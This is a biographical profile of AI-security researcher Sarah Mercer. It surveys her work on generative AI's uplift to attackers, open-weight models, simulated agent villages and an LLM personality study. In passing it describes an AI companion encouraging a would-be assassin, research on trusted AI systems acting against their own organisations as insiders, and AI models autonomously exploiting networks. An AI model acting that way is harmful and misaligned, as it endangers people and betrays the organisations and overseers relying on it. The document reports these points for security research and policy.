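# Sarah Mercer, AI and security researcher at the Alan Turing Institute

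## Who is Sarah Mercer, and what posts has Mercer held?

Dr Sarah Mercer is a computer scientist at the Alan Turing Institute, the United Kingdom's national institute for data science and artificial intelligence (AI). Mercer works in the institute's defence and national security research and writes mostly about generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or computer code on request. Mercer's publications cover how useful generative AI is to people who write malicious software, simulated people, and the risk that a trusted AI system inside an organisation acts against it. Mercer wrote nearly all of them with co-authors.

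Little about Mercer's career is public. The biographical notes that accompany Mercer's publications are three sentences each and mostly describe current work.

### The Turing Institute and CETaS

Horton (2025), in *New Turing Programme Aims to Harness AI for National Priorities*, reported in October 2025 that the Alan Turing Institute had launched a new programme covering defence and national security, environment and sustainability, and health. Horton called it "a major strategic reset". In its exhibitor listing for the London Tech Week trade fair, *The Alan Turing Institute*, the institute promises "sovereign AI capability", meaning models and methods that suit the UK's own needs and leave it a choice over the technology it depends on. Defence comes first in both accounts, so Mercer's field is now one of the institute's main lines of work.

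The Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), a research centre within the institute, aims to inform UK security policy. It publishes long research reports and shorter articles labelled "expert analysis", and Mercer has written for both series. The research report, *The Rapid Rise of Generative AI* (2023) by Janjeva, Harris and colleagues, examines what the technology means for national security. Mercer is the third of its five authors, who drew on published literature and interviews with more than 50 experts from government, universities, industry and civil society. The institute's defence programme supported the research, but the authors state that the views are their own. A CETaS report is therefore outside advice to government and does not represent the policy of the institute or the UK.

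### Language models and generative agents

Most of Mercer's recent work concerns large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers train these models on an enormous body of human writing, which Mercer, Martin and Swatton (2025), in *Applying Psychometrics to Large Language Model Simulated Populations*, describe as books, website articles and social media content. In its basic form, the training teaches a model to predict the next piece of a text. When a user types a request, the model assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next. The software picks one of the likelier candidates, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Repeating this some hundreds of times produces an answer, a story or a computer program. The pick is usually partly random, so the same request can produce different answers, which complicates experiments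 on the models.

A model trained on so much human writing can also imitate a particular sort of person. Mercer and colleagues call this mimicry "fundamentally computational" and ask how far the resemblance extends beyond the surface. Researchers usually study such imitation with generative agents, which are software characters that a language model controls. The term comes from *Generative Agents* (2023), a paper by Park, O'Brien and colleagues at Stanford University and Google. As Stanford HAI's *Computational Agents Exhibit Believable Humanlike Behavior* explains, a programmer normally scripts the background characters of a video game. The Stanford researchers instead gave each character a short biography (a name, an age, a job, a family, some interests and a few habits) and used the language model to generate what such a person would do. The characters got up, made breakfast, went to work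 and chatted with one another.

A language model by itself keeps no record of past events, so Park and colleagues built three functions around it. Observation records what happens near the agent, planning sets out its day, and reflection draws broader conclusions from the stored records. By switching functions off, the researchers found that all three contributed critically to how believable the agents were. Mercer took up the idea within months and built a simulated village of such agents, the subject of the article *Welcome to Willowbrook* (December 2023).

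A multi-agent system is a group of agents that act and communicate in a shared setting. The idea is much older than language models, and the agents can be very simple programs with a few rules each. Researchers are often interested in emergent behaviour, which is behaviour of the whole system that nobody wrote into its parts. In a traffic jam, for example, each driver only follows the car in front, and no driver plans the jam. Both terms matter for Mercer's biography because they connect the recent work with a thesis from 2004.

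### The doctorate

In that year Sarah Jane Mercer received a PhD from Oxford Brookes University with the thesis *A framework for exploiting emergent behaviour to capture 'best practice' within a programming domain*. The thesis starts from inspection, a formal procedure in which colleagues examine work from a software project, such as a design or a program, before anyone relies on it. According to the abstract, inspection significantly reduces defects and helps ensure that the customer gets what the project required. Peer code review is the less formal version, in which programmers read one another's code.

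Both methods depend on reviewers who know what good code looks like, and that knowledge tends to be held by experienced staff. In an undated paper, Mercer and Sue Greenwood, of the Intelligent Systems Research Group at Oxford Brookes, proposed a possible technical answer, a multi-agent system that advises programmers on good practice. An ordinary code checker applies a fixed list of rules until somebody edits it, but these agents learn and adapt their knowledge of programming, so the standards can change over time. Mercer and Greenwood had a working prototype that detected programming defects, and they described its deployment at Her Majesty's Government Communications Centre (HMGCC), a government engineering organisation at Hanslope Park, near Milton Keynes. The paper also gives HMGCC as Mercer's address.

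The Sarah Mercer who wrote the 2004 Oxford Brookes thesis is probably the Turing Institute researcher, though no document from Mercer or the Institute confirms it. The main evidence is a page in the bibliographic database CSAuthors, *Sarah Jane Mercer*, which lists the thesis and three Turing Institute papers from 2025 under a single author. The page also carries an ORCID number, an identifier that distinguishes a researcher's publications from those of others with the same name. The number adds only limited support, because ORCID did not exist in 2004, so someone must have attached the thesis to the record later, and such databases sometimes merge two people.

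The subject matter makes mistaken identity less likely. The thesis concerns emergent behaviour and the related paper a multi-agent system, and Mercer's biographical notes at the Turing Institute mention both as current interests. Two computer scientists called Sarah Mercer are unlikely to share that combination. Attributing the HMGCC post to Mercer rests on the same reasoning. The same person almost certainly wrote the paper and the thesis, given the name, university and topic, but identifying that person as the Turing researcher remains an inference.

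Another Sarah Jane Mercer is a linguist at the University of Graz in Austria. The linguist's degrees and papers do not belong in this record.

### Posts at the Turing Institute

The earliest dated evidence of Mercer at the institute is from December 2023. The biographical notes in both publications from that month list Mercer as a Principal Researcher in the Defence and Security Programme whose work "focuses on the intersection of multiagent systems and generative AI".

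The next dated note is from April 2025 and accompanies *I'm Sorry Dave* by Martin and Mercer (2025), a paper on AI systems as possible insiders. Mercer's title is still Principal Researcher, but the unit is now the Defence and National Security Grand Challenge. Since the rank and field are unchanged, the new wording probably reflects a change in how the institute organises its defence work rather than a new job. According to the same note, Mercer had "20+ years working within cyber security", which means starting no later than spring 2005, close to the date of the doctorate. That would fit an early post at HMGCC, though the note doesn't name an employer.

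A third title appears on *Dr Sarah Mercer*, a profile page at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence and security think tank in London. RUSI lists Mercer as "Principal Research Engineer" at the Turing Institute, with expertise in AI and national security, but gives no date. Martin and Mercer wrote a commentary for RUSI in January 2025, which may be why the profile exists, but this is a guess. The title could belong to an earlier or later post, or loosely describe the same one.

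"Engineer" fairly describes part of Mercer's work. In December 2023 Mercer was providing CETaS with "engineering support", and the CETaS report of that month contains two practical case studies. In one, the research team tried out a tool that gathers public information about a named individual. The other is the simulated village, which Janjeva and colleagues credit to the research team and which Mercer describes in the first person as a system Mercer developed. The support therefore seems to have included building experimental software that a policy report could draw on.

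By April 2025, Mercer was instead described as someone who "contributes to" CETaS by writing reports on generative AI and cyber security. Neither description makes Mercer a member of the centre's staff. The author notes in the 2023 report list Ardi Janjeva as a "CETaS Research Associate", while Mercer and Alexander Harris hold posts in the Defence and Security Programme. Based on these notes, Mercer is a researcher in the institute's defence programme who writes for CETaS.

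There is no dated evidence of a later post, and Mercer's current title is uncertain. The psychometrics paper of August 2025 lists Mercer under the Turing Institute without a job title, and Horton reported the strategic reset two months later. The defence unit survived, and in July 2026 the institute was advertising a permanent position in the Defence and National Security Grand Challenge, at a new research centre called AI for Data-Driven Advantage. The advertisement does not show whether Mercer still works there.

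The larger gap is the nearly two decades between the doctorate and the first Turing publications, for which the biographical notes give no employer. The notes also omit any first degree, the date Mercer joined the institute, and the reason for turning to language models after a long career in cyber security. Mercer writes that the Stanford work on generative agents inspired the simulated village, and the early interest in multi-agent systems makes that choice of project easy to understand, but neither explains the career move. A fuller curriculum vitae may well exist on a professional networking site or in Mercer's ORCID record.

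### Publications

Mercer's known publications since 2023 come in a few formats, which carry different weight. The CETaS pieces are written for policymakers. One of them, *Generative AI in Cyber Security* by Mercer and Watson (2024), is about malicious software and also exists as an unedited draft in what the authors call "a more technical voice". Three papers from 2025 are preprints, posted publicly without waiting for journal review. The quickest was *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* by Mercer, Spillard and Martin (2025), which came out in February, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January. Its authors call it a "think piece" and say they wrote it to a tight timescale, as introductory material.

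Martin and Mercer first set out their argument about insider risk in the RUSI commentary "We need to talk about the insider risk from AI" and expanded it in *I'm Sorry Dave*. They also made a similar argument in a journal article, *How personnel security can inform the new world of AI insider risk*, which Coventry University lists as peer-reviewed. It is the only one of the recent publications with a clear record of journal review.

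Two of Mercer's co-authors have the surname Martin. Paul Martin, who worked on the insider papers, is a professor of practice at Coventry University and a former head of the UK government's Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure. Daniel P. Martin, who worked on the DeepSeek and psychometrics papers, is a colleague of Mercer's at the Turing Institute.

The table leaves out the undated paper with Greenwood and may lack other items.

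| Date | Title | Co-authors | Where published |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | *A framework for exploiting emergent behaviour to capture 'best practice'* | None | PhD thesis, Oxford Brookes University (probable attribution) |
| December 2023 | *The Rapid Rise of Generative AI* | Ardi Janjeva, Alexander Harris, Alexander Kasprzyk, Anna Gausen | CETaS research report |
| December 2023 | *Welcome to Willowbrook* | None | CETaS expert analysis |
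| June 2024 | *Generative AI in Cyber Security* | Tim Watson | CETaS |
| January 2025 | "We need to talk about the insider risk from AI" | Paul Martin | RUSI commentary |
| February 2025 | *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* | Samuel Spillard, Daniel P. Martin | Preprint |
| April 2025 | *I'm Sorry Dave* | Paul Martin | Preprint |
| August 2025 | *Applying Psychometrics to Large Language Model Simulated Populations* | Daniel P. Martin, Phil Swatton | Preprint |
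| Date uncertain | *How personnel security can inform the new world of AI insider risk* | Paul Martin | Peer-reviewed journal article |

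## How much do Mercer and co-authors think generative AI helps attackers?

Between December 2023 and February 2025, Mercer and various co-authors published four works on how much generative AI helps people who mean harm. Their answer, which stayed much the same until the last work, was that AI lets attackers work faster and lets less skilled people attempt more, but that a serious attack still depends on human expertise. Events have supported the claims about speed and less skilled attackers. The claim about human expertise still fits the best evidence on biology, but it no longer fits hacking, where AI systems in 2026 do things that Mercer and Watson judged beyond them in 2024.

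### Old threats at greater speed and scale

*The Rapid Rise of Generative AI*, a 2023 report, draws on expert interviews held between June and September of that year. Janjeva, Mercer and their three co-authors chose the first participants for their expertise and found others through them, so the findings are the opinions of a connected group of specialists, not measurements of harm.

Janjeva and colleagues' main claim is that generative AI mostly amplifies existing risks. They point out that disinformation, fraud and child sexual abuse images are all older than the technology, which adds speed and scale and so exposes more of the population. They hope this view will "dampen unwarranted hysteria" and direct attention to the threats that AI worsens most. They also see an advantage for attackers, because a criminal whose AI-written program fails loses little and can try again, whereas a similar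 error by a defender could cause a serious breach.

Mercer and her co-authors sorted deliberate misuse into digital, political and physical security, following a 2018 report by Brundage and colleagues. Within digital security, they found the clearest agreement about fraud. Fraudsters used to choose between sending many crude messages and writing a few convincing ones, and generative AI makes it easier to do both. The authors were more guarded about hacking. They thought AI would help less technical people to experiment and improve, but were unsure whether it would produce kinds of attack that even the best hackers had not thought of. They wrote that such new attacks would be the most significant long-term worry for national security.

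On political security, interviewees raised disinformation more often than any other risk, but some doubted that AI would transform it. A language model can write hundreds of versions of a false story, but someone still has to get them in front of voters. Investigators also tend to catch such campaigns through suspicious links between accounts, which better writing does not hide. The authors worried more about fakes released in the last few days before a vote, when fact-checkers may not have enough time to respond. For example, fake recordings of politicians' voices spread shortly before Slovakia's election in September 2023.

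On weapons, Janjeva and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked students without scientific training to question chatbots about causing a pandemic. Within an hour, the chatbots had suggested four candidate pathogens. But Janjeva and colleagues argue that people with little training may not know what to ask or be able to tell whether the reply is right. Working with pathogens also takes specialised, hands-on skill, which a chatbot cannot supply, whereas it can write a complete email for a fraudster.

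Hong and colleagues (February 2026) have since tested something close to this argument in a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They studied 153 novices in a real laboratory and found that help from AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks. The result supports the 2023 judgement about hands-on skill, but only for mid-2025 models, which are well behind today's. Klempner (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability*, agrees that lack of capability has held back mass-casualty attacks more than lack of motive, but reports that people who work to prevent violent extremism now see the most advanced models starting to close the capability gap.

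Janjeva and colleagues also doubted that the chatbots of 2023 could do much to radicalise people. They argued that radicalisation mostly starts with a trusted contact and calls for empathy and humour, which were harder for machines. They held this view despite discussing the case of Jaswant Singh Chail, who broke into Windsor Castle with a crossbow and declared a wish to kill the Queen after exchanging more than 5,000 messages with an AI companion that encouraged the plan. They expected extremists to gain more in the short term from using AI to make propaganda for people who already sympathised.

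It is no longer safe to assume, as part of that reasoning does, that chatbots will fail because they are unpersuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues (June 2026) found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. They did not study radicalisation, and getting a stranger to give money is very different from drawing someone into violence. The point about trusted contacts may well still hold.

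Many interviewees thought accidents were a greater danger than attackers. The authors describe "improper AI adoption", in which organisations or individuals acquire and use AI systems unwisely, often because they fear missing out. They compare this to the British Post Office scandal, in which prosecutors relied on faulty accounting software in cases against more than 700 postmasters. The software was not AI, but the authors think the scandal shows the danger of unquestioning faith in technology.

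The UK Government's 2023 assessment, *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, covers the same three domains and also says that AI would amplify existing risks more than create new ones. It differs mostly in tone. Government analysts called the aggregate risk "significant", warned of "technological surprise" and thought it almost certain that unanticipated threats would emerge. They also feared that disproportionate public anxiety would put people off useful AI, while Janjeva and colleagues feared that enthusiasm would lead people to use it where it was unsuitable.

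Several of the report's recommendations concern the AI Safety Institute, which the government had just announced and later renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI). Janjeva and colleagues wanted it to examine how people and institutions use a model as well as what the model can do, and to keep a central register of documentation on AI systems for government departments. They also proposed that when autonomous agents are used in national security work, a human should stay in the loop, the agents should record their actions and decisions, and their developers should document the worst the agents could do. Both of the report's case studies, including the simulated village, used such agents.

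### Can AI write malware by itself?

In *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024), Mercer and Tim Watson took up the question about hacking that the 2023 report had left open. Watson directs the Cyber Institute at Loughborough University and is also a science and innovation director at the Turing. He and Mercer asked which tasks in writing malware (software made to do harm) AI could already automate, how far AI could find and exploit new flaws in other software without human help, and how advances in AI might shape future malware. Their main concern was whether AI could, by itself, create new malware that exploits unknown flaws and gets past the best defences.

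In June 2024, Mercer and co-authors wrote that sophisticated malware still needed an expert, and that the quality of a model's output depended on the skill of the person using it. Models could teach a beginner, fix errors and help with routine scripts, and Microsoft had described five known threat actors using them in roughly this way.

One reason was that language models learn mostly from public examples of malicious code, which tend to be unsophisticated. The best techniques stay secret because they are valuable. A single exploit, or code that takes advantage of a flaw, can sell for up to $7 million. Retraining a model on material from the dark web, as the makers of some criminal products do, would not fill that gap. Mercer and Watson also thought the models could not reason well enough to write good malware, which has to balance what it does against the risk of discovery. They believed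 this took foresight that the transformer, the design behind these models, could not fully supply.

They had less evidence from real attacks. They saw no noticeable rise in new malware after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, but they reported that 75% of intrusions detected that year involved no malware. Criminals could therefore have gained a good deal from AI, for example in writing deceptive emails, without any change in the amount of new malware.

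Mercer and Watson were also cautious about results that pointed the other way. In April 2024, researchers reported that agents running on GPT-4 had exploited 87% of a set of known vulnerabilities after reading public descriptions of them. But the agents could search the web, and another researcher found published exploits for 11 of the vulnerabilities. Mercer and Watson concluded that the agents had most likely looked up the answers. They raised a similar doubt about tests that use well-known flaws, since a model may remember them from training.

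That objection does not apply to the results of 2026, because a model cannot look up a flaw that nobody has yet found. Aybars Tuncdogan writes in RUSI's *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence* that the preview version of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos helped to identify 271 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser alone. Anthropic did not disclose their severity, but an earlier Claude model had found 22 flaws in Firefox, 14 of them high-severity. Claude Mythos also carried out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks in AISI's tests.

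CETaS has changed its account of what AI can do. Computer Weekly's *Cyber experts take an optimistic view of AI-powered hacking* covers the centre's 2026 showcase, where its director, Alexander Babuta, said Claude Mythos could find unknown vulnerabilities in real systems and exploit them autonomously. At the same event, Adam Beaumont, AISI's interim director, described a model that completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. He estimated that a skilled professional would need 20 hours for the same work, and said no earlier model had completed the attack.

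The limits that Mercer and Watson described therefore lasted about two years. They were writing about the systems of 2024 and expected AI's role in cyber attacks to grow. But their reasons implied that the limits would last longer than they did, and they gave some weight to experts who thought GPT-4 might be close to the best its kind of model could do. Lyptus Research has since measured AI's hacking ability by how long a human would need for the tasks it can do. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, that time has doubled about every 5.7 months since 2024. It had reached roughly three hours with the models of early 2026, and 10.5 hours when the researchers let one of them do far more computation.

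Mercer and Watson do suggest in the published paper that a system producing large amounts of malicious code might hit on something new and damaging by accident. Their unedited draft, which now looks more accurate, goes further. In it they imagine AI inventing new attacks, much as the program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016 with a move no human would have considered.

Their advice to defenders has also held up better than their view of the limits. They wanted AI and cyber security specialists to work together, and gave examples of language models already helping to test software. In one, a researcher gave Claude 3 the source code of a small image-decoding library, and the test files it generated exposed four memory errors. Tuncdogan expects defenders to adopt the new tools as they did earlier automated ones, so the danger would be greatest before they catch up. Babuta,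 too, thinks companies can use such models to find and repair their own weaknesses first.

### Who would use it, and how well?

A model's abilities are only part of the risk, because somebody has to want to use them and know how. *Evaluating Malicious Generative AI Capabilities* (Janjeva, Mercer and colleagues, July 2024) examines this risk in malicious code, radicalisation, and weapon instruction and attack planning. Janjeva and Mercer wrote the briefing paper with Tvesha Sippy and Anna Gausen, who had also worked on the 2023 report, and they drew on the literature and the views of government practitioners.

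Mercer and her co-authors were looking for inflection points in risk. CREST's *The growing importance of AI evaluation in addressing security risks*, an article that draws on their paper, describes these as moments when risk rises "non-linearly", so that a modest change brings a large increase in danger. For example, an unskilled attacker gains nothing from a model that writes nine-tenths of a working program if they cannot write the rest, but a small improvement in the model could then give them a program that works. For malicious code, one such point would be the ability to generate sophisticated malware autonomously. For radicalisation, it might be greater social awareness and persuasiveness, and for attack planning, a better grasp of context or a link to specialised AI tools. New regulation or a new application can also change the risk without a technical breakthrough.

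In the 2024 paper, Janjeva and colleagues also consider attackers' readiness to adopt the technology. A group with access to a capable model may not use it because its members lack the skill, distrust the output or already have methods that work. For example, a participant in the 2023 report's workshop on terrorism thought jihadist groups would hesitate to let a chatbot speak for them, because their followers care about who is speaking, and that far-right extremists might mind less.

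This is the case for socio-technical evaluation, which means testing an AI system together with its users and setting. CREST describes three layers, taken from Weidinger and colleagues (2023): what the model can do, what happens when people use it, and how the wider society affects the result. CREST reports that 85.6% of evaluations cover the model's capabilities, 5.3% cover human interaction and 9.1% cover wider effects. The biology experiments show why the balance matters. The MIT exercise showed what information a novice could get from chatbots, while Hong and colleagues tested what novices could then do in a laboratory and got a much less alarming result.

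Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) take the same position in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, arguing that an assessment of cyber risk has to cover how attackers adopt AI and how much damage could follow, as well as what models can do. AISI now investigates whether AI has reached "inflection points" in criminal misuse. Mercer and co-authors also use that term, but AISI may not have taken the idea from them.

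The best evidence on attackers' readiness is a study of cybercrime forums from ChatGPT's release in 2022 to the end of 2025, which Ben Collier of the University of Edinburgh presented at the CETaS showcase. According to Computer Weekly, forum members experimented eagerly with ChatGPT and Claude, but most lacked the basic technical skill to commit cybercrime effectively with them. Products advertised as AI for criminals had little impact. AI did help with the routine administrative programming that criminal businesses, like other small companies, need.

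These findings fit the 2024 paper well, because capability had grown quickly but many would-be users could not take advantage of it. That obstacle may not last. Collier's study ends before the models of 2026, and a system that can complete a 32-step attack requires much less skill from its user than one that only offers advice on code. A more autonomous model can make up for an attacker's lack of skill, so the two things the authors wanted evaluators to assess are not independent.

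### Cheap models that anyone can download

Attackers also need access to a model. The developer of a closed model can refuse requests, watch for abuse and shut down accounts. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the trained parameters and run the model on their own machine, beyond the developer's control. When DeepSeek released R1, Mercer returned to the subject in a brief with Samuel Spillard and Daniel P. Martin, both of the Turing.

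Mercer and colleagues saw the main security implications in two training methods. The first is a simple form of reinforcement learning that rewards a model for correct answers. DeepSeek used it to raise an early version of R1's score on a difficult mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71.0%, and the model began to check its own work and try other approaches without being told to. Researchers in Hong Kong then used a similar method, with only 8,000 mathematics problems, to raise a much smaller model's score on the same kind of competition from 16.7% to 33.3%. The second method is distillation, in which developers train a small model on a large model's worked answers. DeepSeek's small models did better with distillation than with reinforcement learning alone.

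Mercer and colleagues wrote that both methods "could change the risk threshold" for malicious cyber activity, disinformation "and worse". Weak reasoning had been one of the two obstacles Mercer and Watson described in their paper eight months earlier. Now there was a cheap way to improve reasoning in models small enough to run privately, and researchers had already raised concerns about DeepSeek's weak safety guardrails. Mercer and colleagues also asked whether free models might be "good enough" for widespread use, and a model can be useful to a criminal without being the best available.

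Mercer and her co-authors qualified their argument. They noted that outsiders disputed DeepSeek's figure of about $5.6 million for training the base model, and that it was unclear whether the learning method would work for skills without a definite right answer, such as writing stories. That uncertainty is less reassuring for hacking than for propaganda, because a computer can check whether an exploit works.

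The forecast has held up. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, found that two recent Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. The research group Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its index of general capability. Its *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, from October 2026, gives a longer lag of six to seven months for cyber security, which is still within AISI's range.

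The open models are also cheaper to run, according to The Decoder's article on the AISI study, *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. Their safeguards are weaker too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that in tests by the nonprofit SaferAI, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks and none of the biology tasks with possible harmful uses. Even if a developer adds better safeguards to a later version, people who have downloaded the old one can keep using it. AISI calls this "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", but also recognises that open models have benefits, such as privacy and lower cost.

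Refusals and monitoring by the leading companies therefore only delay attackers' access to a new hacking capability, probably by about half a year. The cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, seem to have drawn a similar conclusion. Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* reports their 2026 warning that AI is accelerating "the speed, scale, and sophistication of cyber threats", and interprets it as an admission that nobody can now restrict these abilities to well-meaning users.

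## How well can language models stand in for people?

Mercer has studied this question twice, with a simulated village in 2023 and a personality survey of 310 simulated people in 2025. The individual characters were mostly believable both times, but the villagers' story was inconsistent, and the survey answers only partly resembled those of real people.

### Willowbrook

Willowbrook is a fictional village with a café, a library and a bistro, and language models control its residents. Mercer built it after reading about the Stanford experiment in which Park and colleagues put 25 generative agents into a small world resembling the video game The Sims. The villagers ran on three OpenAI models: davinci-003, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. Janjeva and colleagues included Willowbrook as a case study in a 2023 report. They say it was meant to produce synthetic test data, meaning invented records of daily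 life that could help build other AI systems. They also mention simulating patterns of life for deception.

Mercer wrote a few sentences about each character and place, and the models generated what the characters did and said. Noah Davis, the baker, got up at six, opened the café at eight and took his family to the bistro for dinner. The agents introduced themselves to strangers, served customers and broke off to answer phone calls. Two of them met by chance and discussed whether personalised book recommendations threaten privacy. Mercer counts such conversations as emergent behaviour, because nobody scripted them and they were very hard to produce on demand.

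GPT-4 scored the conversations highly for flow and relevance, but Mercer describes this as letting the model "mark its own homework" and found that it tended to be too positive, even about a simulation it was helping to run. Firm instructions to put accuracy before agreeableness improved the feedback, though the scores still varied slightly between runs.

The villagers' "chirpiness" was one sign that they weren't human. Mercer blames the stage of training in which developers use human feedback to make a chatbot encouraging and supportive. Instructions could make a character curt enough to order a black coffee in two words, but the cheerfulness still showed in some conversations.

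The agents also made mistakes about basic facts. One was working in the library and eating lunch in the café at the same time. GPT-3.5 Turbo sent another to the café's kitchen, instead of a home kitchen, to cook a family meal. Some agents made breakfast again five minutes after eating it, even though the first breakfast was in the prompt.

Many of these errors grew because of how the simulation handled memory. The software had to include an agent's memories in each new prompt, so a badly worded memory could affect everything the agent did next. Mercer gives the example of two characters, Maya and Pedro, who talk about breakfast. The model then writes a separate summary of the conversation for each of them. In Pedro's summary, they "decided on pancakes and berries" and Maya promised crispy bacon, but in Maya's, they "had pancakes and berries" and the bacon was crispy, as if they had already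 eaten. The next prompts build on these summaries, so Pedro could sit down to a breakfast that Maya has already cleared away, and both actions would then become memories too. Mercer calls this accumulation of errors "prompt drift".

The solution was to have the model write one general summary and then rephrase it from each character's point of view. GPT-4 was better at changing the tense or perspective of a sentence than at summarising a conversation twice, and this approach greatly reduced the discrepancies.

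Janjeva and colleagues point out that a muddle about breakfast is trivial, but similar uncertainty in a national security system would matter. They conclude that, for now, people should use such systems as helpers and not put them in charge. One prototype is weak evidence for such a broad conclusion, but they also cite other projects in which language models impressed people early on and then proved hard to make reliable. In 2025 Mercer rebuilt the village with newer models. The agents kept better track of what they were doing, but their conversations were still tidy and polite, and their days still varied little.

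### A personality study without people

Willowbrook could show that agents were believable, but it did not compare them with real people. Mercer and colleagues made that comparison in their 2025 paper by repeating a well-known study from 2004. In that study, the psychologists Michael Ashton, Kibeom Lee and Lewis Goldberg analysed how 310 people had rated themselves on 1,710 adjectives. They found six broad traits, now known as HEXACO: honesty-humility, emotionality, extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness. Other researchers had already given language models short personality questionnaires, but those measure traits that are assumed to exist, while repeating the original study tests whether the traits appear at all.

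Mercer, Daniel P. Martin and Phil Swatton had GPT-4 write 310 short biographies, each with a name, age, job, hobbies, two good qualities and one bad one. They matched the spread of occupations to the 2021 census for England and Wales. Each agent then rated itself on every adjective, using a nine-point scale from "extremely inaccurate" to "extremely accurate", and explained its answer. This produced about 530,000 ratings.

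To find traits in so many ratings, psychologists use factor analysis, which looks for answers that rise and fall together. If people who call themselves sly also tend to call themselves sneaky and deceptive, all three answers may reflect a single underlying difference between people, or factor. An adjective's loading shows how strongly it is tied to the factor, and a minus sign means that it points the opposite way. The researchers decide how many factors to keep and name them after reading the adjectives with the largest loadings. (Mercer and colleagues used principal component analysis, a close relative of the method.)

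Six factors explained 19.71% of the variation in the agents' ratings, similar to the 20.16% in people's. Three of the agents' factors, which the authors named Dishonesty, Introversion and Disagreeableness, were recognisable as the opposites of HEXACO traits, but no factor satisfactorily matched emotionality or conscientiousness. The authors' minimum for success was to recover the four traits that recur most reliably across languages, and the six-factor version recovered only two, extraversion and agreeableness.

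### Why were some reliability scores negative?

The authors also checked whether the adjectives in each factor belonged together, using a statistic called Cronbach's alpha. For *k* adjectives, the formula is:

alpha = *k* / (*k* − 1) × (1 − sum of the variances of the separate ratings / variance of the total score)

When the ratings rise and fall together, the total varies much more than the separate ratings would suggest, and alpha approaches 1. A value above about 0.7 usually counts as acceptable. Three of the six factors scored very well, and the other three had negative values. For each factor, the table shows alpha and how many of the 30 adjectives listed in the paper have negative loadings.

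| Factor | Cronbach's alpha | Negative loadings among 30 adjectives |
|---|---|---|
| Dishonesty | 0.94 | 5 |
| Introversion | 0.97 | 2 |
| Unconventionality | −0.20 | 13 |
| Dominance | −0.47 | 17 |
| Disagreeableness | 0.91 | 5 |
| Provincial | −0.42 | 15 |

The negative values all belong to factors with a nearly even mix of positive and negative loadings. This is what one would expect if the authors had not reverse-scored the negative adjectives (turned a 9 into a 1, an 8 into a 2 and so on). If ratings for "tidy" and "orderly" have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, their alpha is 0.67. If "messy" replaces "orderly" and the correlation is −0.5, alpha falls to −2, even though the answers are just as consistent. Reverse-scoring "messy" brings alpha back to 0.67.

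Reverse-scoring is routine in personality research. According to slides by Heckman (2022), 7 to 10 of the 16 questions for each trait in the standard 100-question HEXACO test need it. The course notes *Psychological Tests and Reliability (LT8)* teach students to do it before calculating alpha. Mercer and colleagues describe other adjustments to the ratings but do not mention reverse-scoring.

The size of the negative values fits the same explanation. If 30 equally variable adjectives are split evenly between the two directions, with correlations of 0.3 in absolute value, their alpha is −0.44 without reverse-scoring and 0.93 with it. The Provincial factor has exactly that split, and its reported alpha is −0.42. This comparison assumes that the authors calculated alpha from the 30 listed adjectives, which the paper does not state. They published their data and code, so another researcher could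 settle the question quickly.

If the adjectives were not reverse-scored, the authors underrate their own agents. They attribute the low scores to "problematic item groupings", but the groupings may be fine. The error would also affect their choice of the best solution. They tried up to 12 factors and preferred 10, because that version had the highest average alpha, at 0.73. In it, emotionality splits into three factors, one of them about masculinity and femininity, and two more factors match no HEXACO trait clearly. The seven-factor version recovered all four core traits, plus a factor running from bold to soft-spoken. With corrected scores, a simpler solution that looks more like the human one might have had the highest alpha. Still, reverse-scoring would not add the missing traits to the six-factor version, so it would still differ from the human result.

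### Whom do the agents represent?

The agents' answers were also more consistent with one another than people's. The highest loading in the six-factor version was 0.91, against 0.66 in the human study, and Mercer and her colleagues take this as a limit on how well agents can simulate people. A real person may admit to being sly but not sneaky, while a devious agent tends to accept all such words. Part of the gap may arise because the two studies rotated the factors differently. The method Mercer's team chose can produce loadings above 1, such as the 1.07 for "womanly" in the ten-factor version.

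All 310 agents gave the same answer for each of seven adjectives, including "homicidal", "sadistic" and "lewd", so the authors had to drop these words. They dropped an eighth because Microsoft's content filter had blocked 225 of the answers. Losing eight words out of 1,710 hardly affects the statistics, and few real people would call themselves homicidal either. But the authors suspect that safety training caused the identical answers, which would make such agents a poor guide to the dangerous people who most concern security researchers. It is also a problem for anyone who hopes to vet AI systems with personality tests.

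The agents were matched to the census only on work. None was over 60, and 200 of the biographies were of men and 102 of women, whereas the 2004 study had 200 women and 110 men. The newer study therefore cannot separate the effect of sex from the effect of being simulated, which matters most for the factor about masculinity and femininity. The agents were also rigid about gender. Nearly 200 male agents rejected both "ladylike" and "unladylike" as extremely inaccurate, although the words are opposites.

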